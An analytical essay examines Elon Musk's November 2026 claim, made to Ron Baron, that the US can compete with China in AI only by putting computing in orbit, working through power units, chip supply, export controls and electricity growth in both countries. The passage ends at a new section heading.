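# Elon Musk's claim that the US must put AI computing in space to compete with China (November 2026)

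## What Musk told Ron Baron, and what his units mean

On 6 November 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, told the investor Ron Baron that the United States can compete with China in artificial intelligence only by putting the computing in space. Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres on the ground, where the chips use a great deal of electricity. An orbital data centre would be one or more satellites that carry the chips, run them on solar power and send the results to Earth. SpaceX is planning a constellation of these satellites, called Starmind, and hopes to launch the first in 2027.

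Musk had argued for computing in orbit for at least a year before this, first citing cost and, by February 2026, a shortage of electricity on Earth. The China remark turns a business plan into a claim about national strategy. It is a strong claim because it means the US has no way to keep up with China using only computing on the ground.

### The interview

Musk spoke with Baron at the 33rd Baron Investment Conference, the annual gathering of Baron's investment firm. Rogers (2026), in *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference*, a report for the trade publication InvestmentNews, described an hour-long talk at the Metropolitan Opera House in Manhattan, which Musk joined by video. 网易's *马斯克再抛惊人目标* (2026), a summary by the financial news service Wallstreetcn on the Chinese portal NetEase, gives the length as about seventy minutes.

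Musk began with a joke about how unpopular data centres have become with their neighbours: "The pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high." When Baron later asked about data centres in space, Musk said SpaceX had already launched one satellite with an Nvidia graphics processor and another with a TPU, Google's own AI chip, and that to the best of his knowledge both were working fine. He said anyone who wants to add a terawatt of AI computing a year, or even 200 gigawatts, has to go to space because "there just isn't enough power on the ground". According to the summary on 网易, average US electricity use is a little over 500 gigawatts, so adding 200 gigawatts of AI each year would mean enlarging the American grid by 40% every year, which Musk dismissed as unworkable.

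The fullest account of what he said about China is RT's *Musk revela qué necesita EE.UU. para competir con China en IA* (2026), from the Spanish-language service of the Russian state broadcaster. RT paraphrases Musk as saying that taking intelligence to space was the only way to compete with China, and that between several hundred gigawatts and one terawatt of computing could be installed there each year. At that scale, he thought, the United States could produce more wealth than China, provided China could not reach the same level of computing power in space.

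With this condition, Musk's claim depends on China being unable to follow the United States into orbit, at least at the same scale, and not only on orbit offering a way around a shortage of electricity. The Spanish wording leaves some doubt about whether Musk was assuming that China will not manage this or saying that somebody should prevent it. The first reading fits a forecast about wealth better, and none of the reports mentions him proposing to obstruct Chinese launches.

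### Who reported the China remark

The remark appeared in Russian and Spanish translation, and the versions differ in how much context they keep. *Маск заявил о необходимости перенести ИИ-мощности в космос для конкуренции с КНР* (2026), from RT's Russian service, quoted the sentence about China and added only that computing in space would use energy more efficiently. *Маск предложил перенести ИИ в космос для конкуренции с Китаем* (Миронов, 2026), an item for the Russian state news site Vesti, made the same two points and added that the move would eventually give the United States an economic advantage. Both Russian items left out Musk's condition about China and the amount of computing he had in mind, which the Spanish report included.

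These three reports probably share a source, since they went online within about twenty minutes of one another on the morning of 7 November and the two Russian ones open with nearly the same sentence. Still, there is little reason to doubt that Musk made the remark. The Spanish report links to a recording of the interview, and its figures (hundreds of gigawatts to a terawatt each year, compared with average US use of 500 gigawatts) match the English and Chinese accounts, which came from other newsrooms. The evidence for the condition is weaker, since only the Spanish report includes it.

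Both the Spanish report and the Vesti item put the word for "artificial" in square brackets, which usually means an editor added it. Musk probably spoke of putting "intelligence" in space, a word he also used that day when he compared the cost of intelligence in orbit with its cost on the ground. Used this way, "intelligence" means a product that chips make in quantity and a company can sell. This helps explain why he goes straight from a sentence about rivalry with China to one about wealth.

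The financial press left out Musk's remark about China. Rogers reported the power shortage, the advantages of sunlight in orbit, the falling cost of launch and the dates for Starmind, but not that remark. The main points in the Wallstreetcn summary also omit it, which is perhaps more surprising given the site's Chinese readership. The summary also misnames the Starmind machines "Starlink computers", after SpaceX's existing internet satellites, and gives Musk's value for computing as $10 per gigawatt. At that price, the 100 gigawatts in his example would be worth $1,000. His figure of a trillion dollars a year requires $10 per watt.

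### What Musk and Baron stand to gain

SpaceX would build, launch and operate the satellites, so Musk was recommending his own company's product. The company also already has a large AI business on the ground. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026), SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and increased its capital spending from $10 billion in the first quarter to $18.4 billion in the second.

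Baron founded his firm, Baron Capital, in 1982, and a large part of its recent fortune comes from Musk's companies. He gave the following figures in a talk to clients in August 2026, which the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) published as *不到2万亿美元的SpaceX还是“白菜价”？*. Between 2014 and 2016 the firm invested about $400 million in Tesla, Musk's car company, and he estimated the gain at $6 billion to $8 billion. From 2017 onwards it invested about $3 billion in SpaceX, at first by buying shares from employees. That holding was worth $25 billion by June 2026 and had fallen by August, but was still above $20 billion. The firm had also bought another $1 billion of shares when SpaceX went public. Baron said he did not plan to sell when the restrictions on his shares ended, and that SpaceX should be held for a lifetime.

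South (2026), in *Ron Baron Bet $25 Billion on SpaceX*, counted 27 purchases of SpaceX shares by Baron since 2017 and reported his projection that the company would one day be worth $40 trillion. The $25 billion in the headline is what the shares were worth, about eight times what Baron had paid. He based the projection partly on data centres in space, which he told his clients SpaceX could have within three years.

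So both men had a stake in the matter, and the interview was not an occasion for hard questions. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and outsiders can check the claims it depends on.

### The same conference a year earlier

Musk had also appeared at Baron's conference on 14 November 2025, again by video link, and The Singju Post published a full transcript. He said then that he could see a path to putting 100 gigawatts of solar-powered AI satellites into orbit each year. His reason for doing so was that, at very large scale, it would be the cheapest way to power and run AI. For comparison, he put the average US electrical load at 460 gigawatts and called 100 gigawatts "roughly a quarter" of that (it is about 22%).

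China hardly came up. Baron complained that Chinese car makers had copied Tesla and asked why other companies could not make the same advances. Musk replied that most companies avoid big risks. He did not link China to AI or space.

In twelve months, the quantity grew from 100 gigawatts a year to a range that ends at ten times as much. Musk's reasoning also changed, partly well before the second conference. In February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing him for the podcast Cheeky Pint, said that chips would be far more expensive to run in space, Musk answered that the issue was the availability of energy. In November he still held that orbit would be cheaper and that the ground could not supply enough power, but he added that the contest with China depended on going to space. A claim that there is no other way needs more evidence than a claim about cost, because it rules out a slow start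 and a mixture of ground and orbit based on which is cheaper in a given place.

### Gigawatts, terawatts and gigawatts per year

Musk measures AI compute, the chips that train and run AI models, by the electric power they draw. This practice is common in the industry and convenient for comparisons with the grid, but the units are easy to confuse.

A watt is a rate. It describes how fast a device uses energy, or how fast a power station produces it, at a given moment. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and a terawatt (TW) is 1,000 gigawatts. To get an amount of energy, one multiplies the rate by a length of time: a data centre that draws one gigawatt for one hour uses one gigawatt-hour. Countries report their electricity use over a whole year in terawatt-hours (TWh), and for the United States the figure is about 4,400. Dividing by the number of hours in a year turns it back into a rate:

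4,400 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.5 TW = 500 GW

This is the average load, the rate at which the country would use electricity if its use were constant all year. Musk's 500 gigawatts is therefore a reasonable round number. His figure of 460 gigawatts from the year before corresponds to about 4,030 terawatt-hours a year. A 9% rise in one year would be far above recent growth in US demand, so the two figures probably measure different things, such as electricity sold to customers and all electricity generated. The argument does not depend on which figure is better.

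The 40% follows directly:

200 GW ÷ 500 GW = 0.4 = 40%

The comparison is fair because AI chips in heavy use run day and night, so 200 gigawatts of them would add close to 200 gigawatts to the average load. But the 40% is a share of today's load, so the yearly increase would stay at 200 gigawatts rather than compound. The load would be 700 gigawatts after one year and 900 after two, and the second year's increase would be 29%.

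Installed capacity is the total power a country's stations could produce if they all ran at full output at once. In the United States it is more than 1,200 gigawatts, well over twice the average load, because demand has peaks, some plants stand idle for much of the year, and solar panels produce nothing at night. Confusing capacity with average load therefore leads to large errors. A solar farm on the ground might deliver a quarter of its rated output averaged over the year, so running 200 gigawatts of chips continuously would take something like 800 gigawatts of solar farms, plus batteries for the night. Nuclear plants run about nine-tenths of the time, so about 220 gigawatts of them would be enough. How much computing a country's new capacity can support thus depends heavily on the kind of capacity it adds. In an orbit with almost constant sunlight, the difference between rated and average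 output nearly disappears, which is a large part of why space appeals to Musk.

Then there are yearly additions, in gigawatts per year, which is how Musk states his targets. "A terawatt a year" means that SpaceX would launch, in each year, new satellites whose chips together draw a terawatt for as long as they work. RT's Spanish report has systems that could generate up to a terawatt of power a year, and a reader could easily take this for a yearly quantity of energy. Musk himself slipped in 2025, when he said that the United States consumes 460 gigawatts "on average per year", before he corrected it to an average load. Additions pile up, so the total in orbit would soon exceed any single year's figure:

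| Added each year | Share of today's average US load | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GW (Musk in 2025) | 20% | 500 GW |
| 200 GW (his example in 2026) | 40% | 1,000 GW |
| 1 TW (his upper figure in 2026) | 200% | 5,000 GW |

The total stops growing once old satellites retire as fast as new ones arrive. Musk told Baron that the value of the computing would mount up year after year because satellites do not evaporate, but they do wear out, and their chips go out of date. Baron assumed a working life of five years in his August talk, as 钛媒体 recorded it. The total would then level off at five times the yearly addition, which is 1,000 gigawatts in the middle row of the table. From that point, SpaceX would have to launch 200 gigawatts a year to keep the total constant.

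Power is also an imperfect measure of computing. Chips improve, so a gigawatt of chips made in 2029 will do more work than a gigawatt made in 2026. The United States and China also use different chips, and the country with better ones can get more computing from the same electricity. Musk expected the whole world to produce 35 to 45 gigawatts of AI chips in 2027, so even his figure of 200 gigawatts a year is between four and six times that output.

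### The argument in six premises

Musk made the remark in passing, without laying out an argument. The following reconstruction draws on the rest of the interview and his earlier statements.

1. Competing in AI depends on compute. Musk's account in 2025 was broader. Success for an AI company, he said then, comes down to talent, hardware and access to data that others lack. For the China remark to hold, hardware has to outweigh the other two. The necessary amount also has to be very large, because 200 gigawatts a year is the lowest rate at which he told Baron that the ground would fail.

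2. The United States cannot power enough of it on the ground, while China can. Musk drew this contrast in the Cheeky Pint interview, where he said that electricity output was close to flat everywhere outside China and rising rapidly inside it.

3. Computers can run well on sunlight in orbit. Musk told Baron that solar panels get 30% more power there, with no atmosphere in the way, and that a satellite needs only a very small battery because it does not have to last through a night.

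4. The cost is bearable. Musk goes further and expects computing in orbit to be far cheaper than on the ground, once SpaceX's large reusable rocket, Starship, has cut the price of reaching orbit by a factor of 100 or more. The China argument can make do with less, since a country that had no other way to keep up might accept a higher price.

5. SpaceX can build at the needed scale in time. This covers the satellites and the chips inside them as well as the rockets. Musk did not say how soon the United States would need them in order to keep up with China.

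6. China cannot match it there. This is the condition in RT's Spanish report.

The premises support different parts of the claim. The need for compute and the shortage of power on the ground together imply that orbit is the only way. If the United States could find the electricity at home, computing in space might still be a good business, but it would be one option among several. The premises about sunlight, cost and scale determine whether orbit is an option at all. The premise about China determines what the United States would gain. If China could follow at the same pace, the United States might still have to go to orbit to avoid falling behind, but it would have no reason to expect the greater wealth that Musk described.

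## What competing with China in AI means

A country can lead in AI by having the best models, owning the most AI compute, or earning the most from AI. Musk's remark, as RT reported it, was about earning more than China. In his argument, compute is the means to that goal, and the quality of the models plays little part. The United States is only slightly ahead in models but very far ahead in compute, so how strong the first premise looks depends on which kind of lead one means.

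### The best models

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs private, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones roughly compares the two countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

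The lag grows daily until the next Chinese release shortens it. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It had been 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, both earlier Chinese models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at about 4.4 months in September using a different method, which compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

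These estimates cover only models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Musk said something similar about Anthropic in a July interview with *The Economist*, which Sina Finance carried in Chinese. A Chinese company that kept its best weights private would also be missing from the comparison, so the true gap could be longer or shorter than three months.

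China has come this close with about a seventh as much compute as the US. Followers probably need less compute than leaders, since they can copy methods that the leaders found by trial and error and can train on the output of the leaders' models. If so, more American compute would not necessarily widen the gap between American and Chinese models. Musk's argument could still hold, because when two countries have models of similar quality, the one with more chips can run more copies of them and do more work.

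### The stock of AI compute

The United States has a large lead in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China about 11% when measured in gigawatts and assumes this will rise to around 15% by 2031. It also draws on Epoch AI's data, so the two estimates are not independent.

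Chip counts allow a rough check. Analysts often measure AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the performance of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which would then be about two million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China's share would be about 12%.

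The gap is also visible at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that the Chinese technology company Huawei has filled with its own Ascend chips. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about fourteen times the computing capacity. Horinger has 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while a real H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, or perhaps twice that with its share of the server and the network. Huawei is therefore using extra electricity to make up for weaker chips. China has electricity to spare for this, but extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

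The American lead is vulnerable because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war or blockade there would hurt both the US and China, but it would hurt China more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to shocks in the supply of semiconductors.

### The wealth that AI produces

China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. This roughly tenfold gap is much closer to the sevenfold gap in compute than to the small gap in models. That somewhat supports Musk's view that wealth follows compute, although cause and effect probably run both ways, since companies with more revenue can buy more chips.

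Revenue is also an incomplete measure of wealth. Mozilla found that open models came within a few points of the closed leaders at 30% to 60% of the price. A company gains more by doing the same work with a cheap model than with an expensive one, but the cheap model adds less to its seller's revenue. Users outside China can also download Chinese models and keep the gain.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. It describes investors' fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading AI companies' profit margins. Chip owners have less to fear, because a free model still needs a computer to run on. Fireworks, an American company that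 runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. If most of the value shifts from models to the machines that run them, Musk's emphasis on compute looks better.

### A trillion dollars a year from 100 gigawatts

With the unit corrected to watts, Musk estimates that 100 gigawatts of computing would earn $1 trillion a year even if its value fell to $10 per watt. His second example in the summary on 网易, $5 trillion a year at $50 per watt, is also consistent with this correction. Musk said each year's launches would add another $1 trillion a year, so the $10 must be what one watt of chips earns in a year rather than a one-off price.

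Ten dollars per watt a year is well below what Musk says his company can charge today. He told Baron that a data centre costing about $35 billion would rent for about $50 billion a year. He did not give its size then, but he also described building a power plant of more than a gigawatt for the company's site in Memphis. If the data centre draws about a gigawatt, it would earn around $50 per watt a year, so Musk's $10 figure already allows for an 80% fall in rent.

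Value may not stay proportional to compute as the supply grows. Customers put the first chips to the uses that pay best. Later chips go to less valuable work, and competition pushes down the price of all computing. Suppose value per watt fell by 20% each time the supply doubled. Going from 100 gigawatts to a terawatt is a little over three doublings, so each watt would lose about half its value, and ten times the computing would bring in a little under five times the money. Better chips would raise the value of each watt, because each watt would do more. Nobody knows the real rate, but the only assumption more favourable than strict proportion is that value per watt rises with supply.

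Musk's own estimates of AI's economic value imply a limit. He told Baron that digital superintelligence would add 20% to 30% to the world economy, or about $25 trillion. In an October interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he put the gain from text-only AI at about $30 trillion, according to Huxiu's Chinese summary. The table compares $25 trillion with what satellites would earn at a constant $10 per watt, if they worked for five years.

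| Launched each year | Running after five years | Yearly value at $10 per watt | Share of the $25 trillion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 500 GW | $5 trillion | 20% |
| 200 GW | 1,000 GW | $10 trillion | 40% |
| 1 TW | 5,000 GW | $50 trillion | 200% |

At 100 gigawatts a year, the estimate is consistent with the rest of what Musk said. At a terawatt a year, the satellites would have to earn twice as much as the whole world gained from digital AI, so the value per watt would have to fall to $5 at most. In practice it would be lower, because data centres on the ground would earn part of the money and users would keep part of the gain. Musk's way past this limit is humanoid robots. He told Isaacson that they could set off exponential growth by letting AI do physical work, so the wealth he promises at the upper end of his range depends on robots as well as satellites.

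Whether all this would make the United States richer than China also depends on the measure. The American economy is already larger at market exchange rates, while China's is larger after adjusting for its lower prices. An extra $5 trillion a year would be about a sixth of the present American economy, but the United States would receive it only if the gains went to American companies and users.

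### Why China has so few chips

China has plenty of electricity but is still far behind in compute, so one might object that electricity cannot decide the contest. Musk accepts both facts. He told *The Economist* that chips are the bottleneck in China, while power is the bottleneck elsewhere, and that Chinese companies could well lead in AI if they had enough compute. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* quotes him as saying in February that China would be turning out vast numbers of chips if it could buy the tools for the most advanced processes. In his view, the limiting factor was that China had not replicated ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon.

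Export controls prevent China from buying these tools. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to AI processors. The Dutch government blocks exports of ASML's best machines. The United States has both tightened and loosened its rules on finished chips. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case.

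*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues against such sales. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so three million of them would be about one and a half times the two million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025. A single licensing decision could therefore change the balance of computing power between the US and China more than years of Chinese chip manufacturing.

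The controls are not fully effective. Between 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this mismatch consistent with large-scale smuggling. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad that they could not import. Lambert (2026) was still discussing this "remote access loophole" in *Podcast #21* on 2 December.

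China produces little AI compute of its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and without foreign memory the share could fall to around 1% by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this gap should narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures put Nvidia's output at about a hundred times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

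CFR's estimate for Huawei is lower. It says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a starting point of less than 0.5%. The two estimates differ, but by either one, China's problem is chips. Software adds to the problem. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the programs developers need to use Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented, so Chinese companies prefer Western chips when they can get them.

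### Musk's forecast for Chinese chips

On 23 September 2026, Musk told CCTV's finance channel, part of China's state broadcaster, that China would solve its compute problem faster than most people expected. He roughly estimated that it would close the gap within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029, through lithography (printing circuits) and chipmaking.

Musk's argument depends on this forecast. The United States now has the chips but, in his view, is running out of power, while China has the power but lacks the chips. Once China has both, the American advantage would disappear unless the United States found a new source of electricity. His timetable for computing in orbit is similar. He told Baron, as Rogers reported, that Starmind would reach "very, very large volume" in 2029.

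Evidence on Chinese manufacturing suggests a later date. Epoch AI projects that in 2028, the first year in Musk's range, Huawei's output will be around 1% of Nvidia's without foreign memory. Huawei does not seem to expect to have the best lithography machines soon, since it is trying to work around the lack of them by stacking circuits vertically. The first AI chip made this way should arrive in 2030. Musk gave no evidence for his timeline, though Mowshowitz's warning to his readers, "If Elon Musk gives you a timeline on something, it means nothing," is too harsh as a general rule.

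Two points support Musk's claim. Closing the gap might mean only that China could meet its own demand, which is easier than matching the United States. The chips America already has also protect its lead less than they seem to. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI compute had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the chips running at the end of any year are less than a year old. If China ever matched American yearly output, most of the American lead in total compute would disappear within two or three years.

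If Musk is right about China's chip supply, the American position would depend on how fast the country could add electricity, on the ground or in orbit. But that would weaken another part of his argument, which requires that China be unable to match the United States in space. If China had enough chips for its data centres, it could put some of them on satellites, limited only by its rockets and satellite factories.

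If Musk is wrong, the United States can stay far ahead of China while adding much less than 200 gigawatts of AI computing a year. If China received between 10% and 15% of the AI chips that Musk expects the world to make in 2027, it would add about 3.5 to 7 gigawatts. The 200 gigawatts a year that Musk says could not be built on the ground is nearly thirty times the higher figure. Computing in orbit might still be profitable, but the United States would not need it to compete with China.

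Musk might answer that he is comparing American AI with China's whole economy, not just its chips. Mowshowitz sums up Musk's position in February this way: China is already more productive and will win unless AI and robots change the outcome. If so, the United States needs a huge amount of compute even if China has very little. That is a more coherent argument for hundreds of gigawatts, but it depends heavily on the estimate of what each watt will earn.

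### Competing with less electricity

Developers can also get more from AI without using more electricity. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches Musk's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up a model). Its developers did this by choosing and cleaning the training data more carefully. Musk told CCTV that Chinese models were close to the best in the world in performance per unit of compute. A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers good reason to work on this kind of efficiency.

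Efficiency gains spread easily, though, especially when developers publish their models and methods. If both countries learn to do twice as much with each chip, the United States becomes richer without building any power stations, but the ratio of its output to China's stays the same. Better chips are easier to keep from a rival than better methods, and the United States benefits there from the export controls and Nvidia's growing advantage.

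American companies could also move chips from one use to another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of compute because others held most of it. This can continue for a few years, after which the leading companies could grow only as fast as the total supply. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

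Tighter chip controls would change the ratio by slowing the growth of China's compute. If smuggled chips make up about a third of that compute, stopping the trade would slow growth considerably and use no American electricity. Closing the loophole for rented chips would have a similar effect. Critics, including Nvidia, say that controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Musk's forecast gives this objection some force, since controls are worth much less if China can replace the missing chips by 2029. But even then, the controls would have given the United States several years to build power plants.

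### Agreement instead of a race

The two governments could also agree on limits. Musk suggested to CCTV that the United States and China set up a working group on the regulation of AI safety. He said that neither country could regulate AI alone and that the rules should treat models from all countries fairly. He had earlier proposed to *The Economist* that developers give their competitors a week or two to test any much stronger model for dangers before releasing it. Companies could start doing this at once, and Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part. He argued that competitors have the skill to find problems and every reason to report them.

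Neither proposal would end the contest he described to Baron. Both concern model safety, so a country could follow them fully and still add as much compute as it liked. Musk does not seem to think anything stronger is possible. He told Isaacson that technological competition between countries was a fact and that no individual could stop it.

Others want a stronger agreement. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, who calls for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Such a treaty would probably have to limit compute, and inspectors could check some of it from a distance because large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment. Under such a limit, neither country would need hundreds of gigawatts a year to keep up with the other. But the limit would require a level of trust between the US and China that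 is hard to imagine at present, given their dispute over chips.

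## Whether the US can build enough power on the ground

Without a treaty on compute, each country can run as many AI chips as it can obtain and power. Musk expects electricity to hold the United States back, and he is right that China is adding far more of it. China's average electricity use grew by about 56 gigawatts in 2025, while average American generation is growing by about 13 gigawatts in 2026. But even China's growth is well below the 200 gigawatts a year at which Musk says building on the ground fails, and American companies have several ways to power data centres without waiting for the public grid.

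### The warning to the G20

In February Musk said that electricity output was almost flat everywhere except China. On 1 September 2026 he told G20 technology ministers by video that analysts expected AI chips to be short of at least 15 gigawatts of power in 2027, according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). He later told Baron that the world would make 35 to 45 gigawatts of AI chips that year, so at least a third of them would have no electricity to run on.

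Musk explained the shortfall by saying that chip production was rising by 40% to 50% a year and available power outside China by only 10% to 20%. His figure for power can't refer to all electricity, which is growing much more slowly, so he probably meant power that data centres can use. The comparison understates his case in one respect, because chip production is a yearly addition while available power is a total. Even if factories made the same number of chips every year, data centres would need more electricity each year to run the new chips alongside the old ones. But neither rate is fixed, since companies order fewer chips when they can't power them and pay more for power when it is scarce.

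Musk brought China into it at the same meeting. 정 (2026), in *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"*, a report for a Korean news site, has him warning that a power shortage could hand China the lead in AI. That was two months before he spoke to Baron. When CCTV asked him about it later in September, he replied that he had only stated facts: China generated more electricity than the United States, Europe and India combined. If the Chinese used as much per person as Americans do, he added, their country would use three or four times as much as the United States. (He has not been consistent about what matters most. In an earlier interview on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast, which The News International's *Elon Musk says one factor could decide who wins AI race* (2026) reported, he said the race would go to whoever controlled the chip factories.)

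As an example of the shortage, he also said that Google and Anthropic rent computing from SpaceX because SpaceX built its own power plants, according to 董's report for Wallstreetcn, *G20峰会上，科技大佬盯上AI基建“电力”和“人力”瓶颈！*. The example supports his warning about the grid, but it also shows that a company can power computing on the ground without relying on the grid.

### American and Chinese electricity

The United States used a record 4,195 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to TechNews 科技新報's *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026). That is an average load of 479 gigawatts. China used 10,368 terawatt-hours, or 1,184 gigawatts on average, and S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) puts the growth over 2024 at 5%. 国家统计局, China's statistics bureau, reports lower figures of 9,716 terawatt-hours generated and 2.2% growth, but it counts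 only the larger producers and so misses many small solar installations.

For China, 5% growth in one year is about 490 terawatt-hours, or 56 gigawatts of extra average load. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) forecasts that US generation will rise by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours* (2026). That is about 13 gigawatts of extra average load in 2026 and 6 in 2027. "Almost flat" is therefore a little out of date for the United States, although part of the 2026 rise came from air conditioning in a hot summer. Demand is rising fastest in the commercial sector, which includes data centres. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026 and 2027* (2026) puts that sector's growth at 3.7% in 2026.

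The gap in new power stations is wider, as the table shows (capacity in gigawatts). The American figures come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high in 2026* (2026), and the Chinese figures for solar and wind from PVTIME's *315GW+119GW*. The Chinese total follows from Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026), which reports that capacity grew by 16.1% to 3,890 gigawatts.

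| | US additions, 2025 | US plans, 2026 | Chinese additions, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27 | 43 | 315 |
| Wind | under 6 | 12 | 119 |
| Gas, coal, nuclear, hydro and other | 5 or more | 7 | about 105 |
| Batteries | 15 | 24 | not in the total |
| Total | 53 | 86 | about 540 |

American developers don't always build as much as they plan. In the middle of 2025 they expected to add 64 gigawatts that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025), but they added 53. Building in China has slowed down. 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) puts the country's solar capacity at 1,330 gigawatts at the end of October 2026, only about 130 more than at the end of 2025. The Chinese power industry still seems to expect more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026 and demand growth of 5% to 6%, according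 to Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*, a machine translation whose title gets the name of the industry's association wrong.

### Why a gigawatt of solar supplies less than a gigawatt of gas

The share of its capacity that a power station produces on average is its capacity factor:

average output = capacity × capacity factor

A nuclear plant has a capacity factor of about 0.9, since it stops only for refuelling and repairs. A gas plant can reach about 0.85 if its owner wants constant power, though many run far less because other electricity is cheaper for part of the day. Solar has a much lower capacity factor because of night and cloud. According to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026), solar made up 13% of American capacity in September 2026, but EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts its share of the year's electricity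 at 8%. American power stations as a whole average about 40% of full output, so these shares imply a capacity factor of about 0.25 for solar, less than a third of what gas or nuclear plants can reach. A battery stores electricity for later use but generates none, and it loses some in the process.

By this measure, the 86 gigawatts that American developers plan to add in 2026 would supply about 21 gigawatts on average: 11 from solar, 4 from wind (assuming a capacity factor of 0.35), and 6 from gas and other sources. If developers fall as far short of their plans as they did in 2025, the average would be about 17 gigawatts. Retirements would reduce this a little further. Foley, an American law firm, cites an EIA projection that fossil and nuclear capacity will fall by almost 5 gigawatts by May 2027.

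The Chinese figures shrink even more. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). That implies a capacity factor of around 0.15, partly because developers finished many of the projects too late in the year to contribute much. At that rate, China's 434 gigawatts of new wind and solar would supply about 65 gigawatts on average. If all its other new stations ran at 85% of capacity, which hydroelectric dams can't, they would supply another 90 gigawatts. The total of about 155 gigawatts is a generous upper limit and more than seven times the American figure for 2026.

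China also has more unused capacity in its existing power stations. In the first ten months of 2026, they ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full output, 第一财经 reported. That is about a third of the time, and 214 hours less than a year earlier. Some of the fall reflects the growing share of solar, which cannot run all day. But the fall also means capacity is growing faster than demand, and a new data centre can draw on plants that would otherwise stand idle. This evidence supports Musk's comparison of the two countries on this point.

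### What slows an American data centre

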